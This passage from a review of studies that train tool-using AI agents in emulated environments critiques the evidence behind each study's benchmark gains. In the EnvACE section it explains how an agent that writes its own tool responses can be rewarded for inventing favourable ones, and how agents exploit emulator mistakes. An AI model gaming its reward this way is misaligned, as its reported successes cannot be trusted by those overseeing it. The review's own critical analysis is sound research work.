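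The WebArena result needs more caution. The researchers could run only four servers, which limited real training to four sessions at a time, and the benchmark's scoring program misjudged some attempts. Real training was therefore a weak control, though a developer who can't run more servers faces the same choice between emulation and limited real training. DreamGym's success rates on WebArena are above 30% in one passage of the paper but 9.1% to 14.5% in its results table. DreamGym's average gain over real training is about nine of the 165 test tasks.

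DreamGym's results table lists its use of real data as zero, but that counts only the reinforcement learning. To train the experience model, the researchers used between 3,600 and 5,200 recorded trajectories per environment. They mention roughly ten steps per trajectory, which makes 36,000 to 52,000 real steps. Recordings can be reused and don't require a live environment during training, but counting them makes the reduction from 80,000 steps smaller than the table shows.

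### A handful of office tasks

Li and colleagues used Simia-RL to train a Qwen2.5 7B model that had already been fine-tuned on emulated trajectories, with o4-mini as both emulator and judge. Training ran for 64 GRPO steps, with 16 attempts per task. In one experiment, they trained the model on OfficeBench tasks that involve a single application and tested it on tasks that involve two or three.

| Training after fine-tuning | Two applications | Three applications |
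|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Real OfficeBench software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Emulated by o4-mini | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The scores imply a total of 106 test tasks, of which the emulated run solved about five more than the real one. Assuming the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in favour of real training to about 18 in favour of emulation. Chance differences between training runs add to this uncertainty, and Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, which would help show how large those differences are. They also don't specify whether the control's rewards came from o4-mini or from OfficeBench's own checks.

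The result is therefore compatible with emulation being better, equal or somewhat worse. An advantage for emulation is plausible because the emulator had the files behind each task in its prompt and gave more informative error messages than the real software, but 106 tasks and one run of each kind are too few to establish it.

On τ²-bench, the same method raised the average score from 40.1% to 42.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 49.3% to 51.0% for Qwen3 8B. The benchmark has 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, so the larger gain equals about one airline task and three or four retail tasks. There was no control, because training on the real τ²-bench would also have required a simulated customer.

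Two other teams later tested 8-billion-parameter Simia models on tools outside Simia's training domains. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, the Simia-RL model scored 38% on airline tasks, compared with 24% for the original Qwen3 8B, but 2.0% on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where the original scored 39.9%. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in what appears to be a Simia model, which scored 51% against 28% on airline tasks and 1.5% against 42.1% on BFCL multi-turn tasks.

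Losses this large look more like a failure to format tool calls correctly than a loss of understanding. In Xu and colleagues' test, the trained model did better than the original at recognising when no available tool fits a request, but this is easy for a model that rarely produces a valid call. The heavy fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is a more likely cause than the 64 steps with an emulator. Whatever the cause, an agent can improve on the tools it practised and become almost useless with others.

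### Invented worlds against live search

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a larger comparison, also on web search. The developers built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented but consistent facts. One might contain a 2029 ranking of invented smartphone models from real brands. A program queries the database to get a correct answer, and a language model writes a question that fits it.

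An invented world forces the agent to search and makes it less likely to pick up false beliefs about the real world, as it might from a made-up page about a real company. The emulator's instructions require search results that hint at the answer without giving it, so the agent has to open several pages and combine the partial information in them.

The models were tested on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table from the real web. After training, the score for individual table cells rose from 34.0 to 50.3 for a 35-billion-parameter model, but only from 70.1 to 74.0 for a 397-billion-parameter one.

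The developers also trained the smaller model with a live search engine as a control. Over the first 60 training steps, the emulated run reached 50.3 and the live run 45.6. Both agents learned to search less, going from about 5 searches per attempt to 3.5. The agent in the emulated run went from opening 2.5 pages to 4.0, while the agent in the live run dropped to 1.5 because real search results often gave it enough information to proceed.

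This shows how an emulator can train a specific habit, in this case opening more pages, which is useful on WideSearch. It doesn't show that emulated results are better than real ones. The instructions deliberately made the emulated results less informative, and a program could do the same to live search results by shortening their snippets. The comparison also stops the live run at 60 steps, so it might have caught up later.

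### Tool calls with and without instructions

For structured tool calls, *Qwen-AgentWorld* compares two kinds of emulated training. In the plain version, the emulator only responds to calls. In the controlled version, it also follows instructions to inject errors and withhold results. Both tests use real software, and a program checks the outcome.

| Training of the 35B agent | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
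|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Plain emulation | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Controlled emulation | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The paper reports a gain of 12.3 points on MCPMark, but its scores for the six task categories imply a slightly smaller one. They correspond to 29 of 127 tasks solved before training, 33 after plain emulation and 43 after controlled emulation, so the gain from controlled emulation is 11 points over the score before training. With a single run per task, the 95% interval for that gain is roughly 0 to 22 points.

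*Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes plain emulation's failure to a lack of grounding. The prompts for controlled training include a summary of each task's hidden state, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the plain emulator also had it. If it didn't, the agent may have benefited from more accurate responses, and the injected failures may have mattered less. Training with the summary but without injected failures would settle this.

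The developers didn't train an agent on the real tools for comparison. They probably could have, because the training tasks came from real tool servers.

A third experiment varied the emulator. The agent practised in the 4,000 emulated OpenClaw environments described earlier. With Qwen-AgentWorld as the emulator, the agent's scores on two tests rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With the general model Qwen3.6-Plus, the agent hardly improved, scoring 66.7 and 47.8. Qwen3.6-Plus had also been less accurate at emulating recorded tool calls, scoring 55.3 points to Qwen-AgentWorld's 68.2. Together with the ZeroSearch results, this suggests that better emulators train better agents.

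### One small model in every role

TRUSTEE, the system in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, tests how little a developer needs to train an agent in an emulated environment. A free model, Qwen3 8B, simulates every role in the environment, and the tools are only names and parameters from a public collection.

A difficulty level controls each batch. It rises when the average reward exceeds 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and falls when the average drops below 0. Higher levels bring more tools, longer conversations, vaguer requests and stricter judging.

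In the main experiment, the agent was also Qwen3 8B, so it couldn't learn from a stronger model. Its BFCL multi-turn score still rose from 39.9% to 46.4%, about 52 more tasks out of 800. BFCL runs the tools for these tasks, while its single-turn tests mostly compare the agent's call with a reference. On τ²-bench, the agent solved one more airline task, three more retail tasks and two more telecom tasks, gains that could easily be due to chance.

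The researchers attribute the improvement to the environment model's extra information, which includes the user's goal and the list of expected tools. With this information, a model can often recognise a mistake that it would have made without it. When the researchers hid the expected tools from the environment model, the multi-turn score fell to 44.4%, and hiding the goal lowered it to 43.0%.

Still, in a test on 410 attempts with mostly known outcomes, 28% of those the judge accepted were wrong. The method is also sensitive to its settings. When the number of tools was fixed at the highest difficulty throughout, the multi-turn score fell to 27.4%, well below the untrained model's. The 46.4% may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers compared settings on BFCL itself.

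For the untrained base version of the model, scores on two single-turn BFCL tests rose from 8% to 84% and from 5% to 73%. The ordinary Qwen3 8B scores 88% and 80% on the same tests without this training. The base model probably could already choose the right tool and had to learn how to write the call.

TRUSTEE has no control experiment with real tools. The closest comparison is with EnvScaler, whose agents train in environments that run as programs. On multi-turn BFCL tasks, TRUSTEE did slightly better with Qwen3 8B (46.4% against 44.5%) and slightly worse with Qwen3 4B (35.6% against 38.8%). Training the 8B model took 30 hours with TRUSTEE and 170 with EnvScaler. But each system used its own training tasks, so the similar scores don't isolate the effect of emulation.

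### When the agent writes its own tool responses

Xu and colleagues removed the separate emulator. In EnvACE, the agent makes a tool call, switches roles to write the tool's response, and continues from that response. They took their training tasks from CM2, which scores attempts with checklists, and used a 30-billion-parameter judge.

EnvACE rewards the model in both roles, so a successful attempt makes both the agent's calls and the invented tool responses more likely. For example, the model might make four attempts at the Denver booking, all with the same number of turns. In two, it writes that the card is valid, and the booking succeeds. In the other two, it writes "payment not found", and the attempt fails. EnvACE computes the advantage as the reward minus the average for that role, without dividing by the standard deviation, so the responses that accept the card get +0.5 and the errors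 get −0.5.

This reward does not favour accuracy. An agent that trains against a fixed emulator can find and exploit its mistakes, but here training can create new ones by making the emulator's responses more favourable to the agent. The main safeguard is the judge, which would have to detect when a success depended on an unrealistic response.

The 8-billion-parameter EnvACE agent improved on tools it hadn't invented. Its average over three benchmarks rose from 28.5 to 32.9, and its τ²-bench score rose from 30.0% to 36.7%. The results for smaller models are less convincing. The 4-billion-parameter agent's average rose by only 0.6 points, and its multi-turn BFCL score fell from 37.3% to 29.6%. An 8-billion-parameter EnvScaler agent averaged 31.9, one point below EnvACE, but did better on multi-turn BFCL tasks (52.3% against 45.3%).

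EnvACE can also use its second role after training. The agent rehearses a task privately, reviews the attempts and then acts once with the real tools. This could help even if the rehearsed details are wrong, as long as the agent checks them against the real responses.

### Which studies had a control?

| Study | Emulator | Source of reward | Do the test tools run? | Control in the real environment |
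|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, ZeroSearch | Fine-tuned 14B model with the correct answer | Word overlap with the correct answer | Yes, Google | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, DreamGym | Fine-tuned 8B model with retrieved examples | The emulator | Yes | Yes, but on only four servers for WebArena |
| Li and colleagues, Simia-RL | o4-mini with a reference conversation or task files | o4-mini | Yes | For OfficeBench only |
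| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, search | Qwen-AgentWorld with an invented world | Answers from the invented database | Yes, the live web | Yes, for 60 steps |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, tool calls | Qwen-AgentWorld with instructions | Success criteria written for each task | Yes | No |
| *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, TRUSTEE | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | τ²-bench and multi-turn BFCL | No |
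| Xu and colleagues, EnvACE | The agent itself | A 30B judge | τ²-bench and multi-turn BFCL | Not in the main comparison |

Two of the four controls concern web search, where the agent only reads. Only OfficeBench and DreamGym's environments let the agent change anything. None of the controls covers a booking service or another business system with its own rules, where state drift and false successes should do the most harm.

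### Feedback, variety or computing time?

An emulated run can beat a real one for reasons that have little to do with emulation, and better feedback is the best supported of these. ZeroSearch lost most or all of its lead over Google when the noise stopped increasing gradually, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* got most of its improvement on tool calls only after adding instructions. In both cases, the developers controlled what the agent encountered. They could have done some of this with real tools by hiding search results or injecting errors, which would have given the real runs the same benefit.

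The variety of training tasks matters too. When Chen and colleagues removed DreamGym's task curriculum, which generates new tasks, its success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. The 63.9% matches DreamGym's result for Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. Training on the real site, without a task generator, gave 65.0%. On the original tasks alone, then, training on the emulated site seems to have been nearly eight points worse than training on the real one, and new tasks made up most of the difference. Real environments can also run new tasks, but someone has to confirm that each task is possible there, whereas an emulator can adapt its responses to fit the task.

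Extra computing time is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. The gains given above for TRUSTEE and EnvACE are measured against the same models without further training, so they include any benefit from extra practice. Both papers also compare against trained agents, but most of those agents learned from different tasks, so differences in the data could also explain the results. The *Qwen-AgentWorld* experiments are more informative because its plain emulation run and its run with Qwen3.6-Plus both included reinforcement learning, and neither helped much. If those runs were as long as the successful ones, computing time alone can't explain the gains.

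Another result from the same paper complicates this. The developers trained the 35-billion-parameter model only to predict how environments respond, with no tool calls or multi-turn tasks. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, almost as much as after practice in invented worlds, and its BFCL average rose from 62.3 to 71.3. They suggest that the model learned to predict the result of an action before taking it. Consistent with this, the share of correct predictions in its reasoning on terminal tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. But almost any further reinforcement learning might have improved this model's WideSearch score. A run of similar length on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, would help separate the two explanations.

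Emulation can also speed up training. DreamGym took between a fifth and a third as long to train as the real WebArena runs, and GTM also shortened training. This advantage appears when emulated and real environments are compared at equal time or cost, but not at equal numbers of steps. A developer choosing between emulated and real tools will usually care about cost, but a comparison at equal steps is the better test of whether agents learn as much from emulated responses as from real ones.
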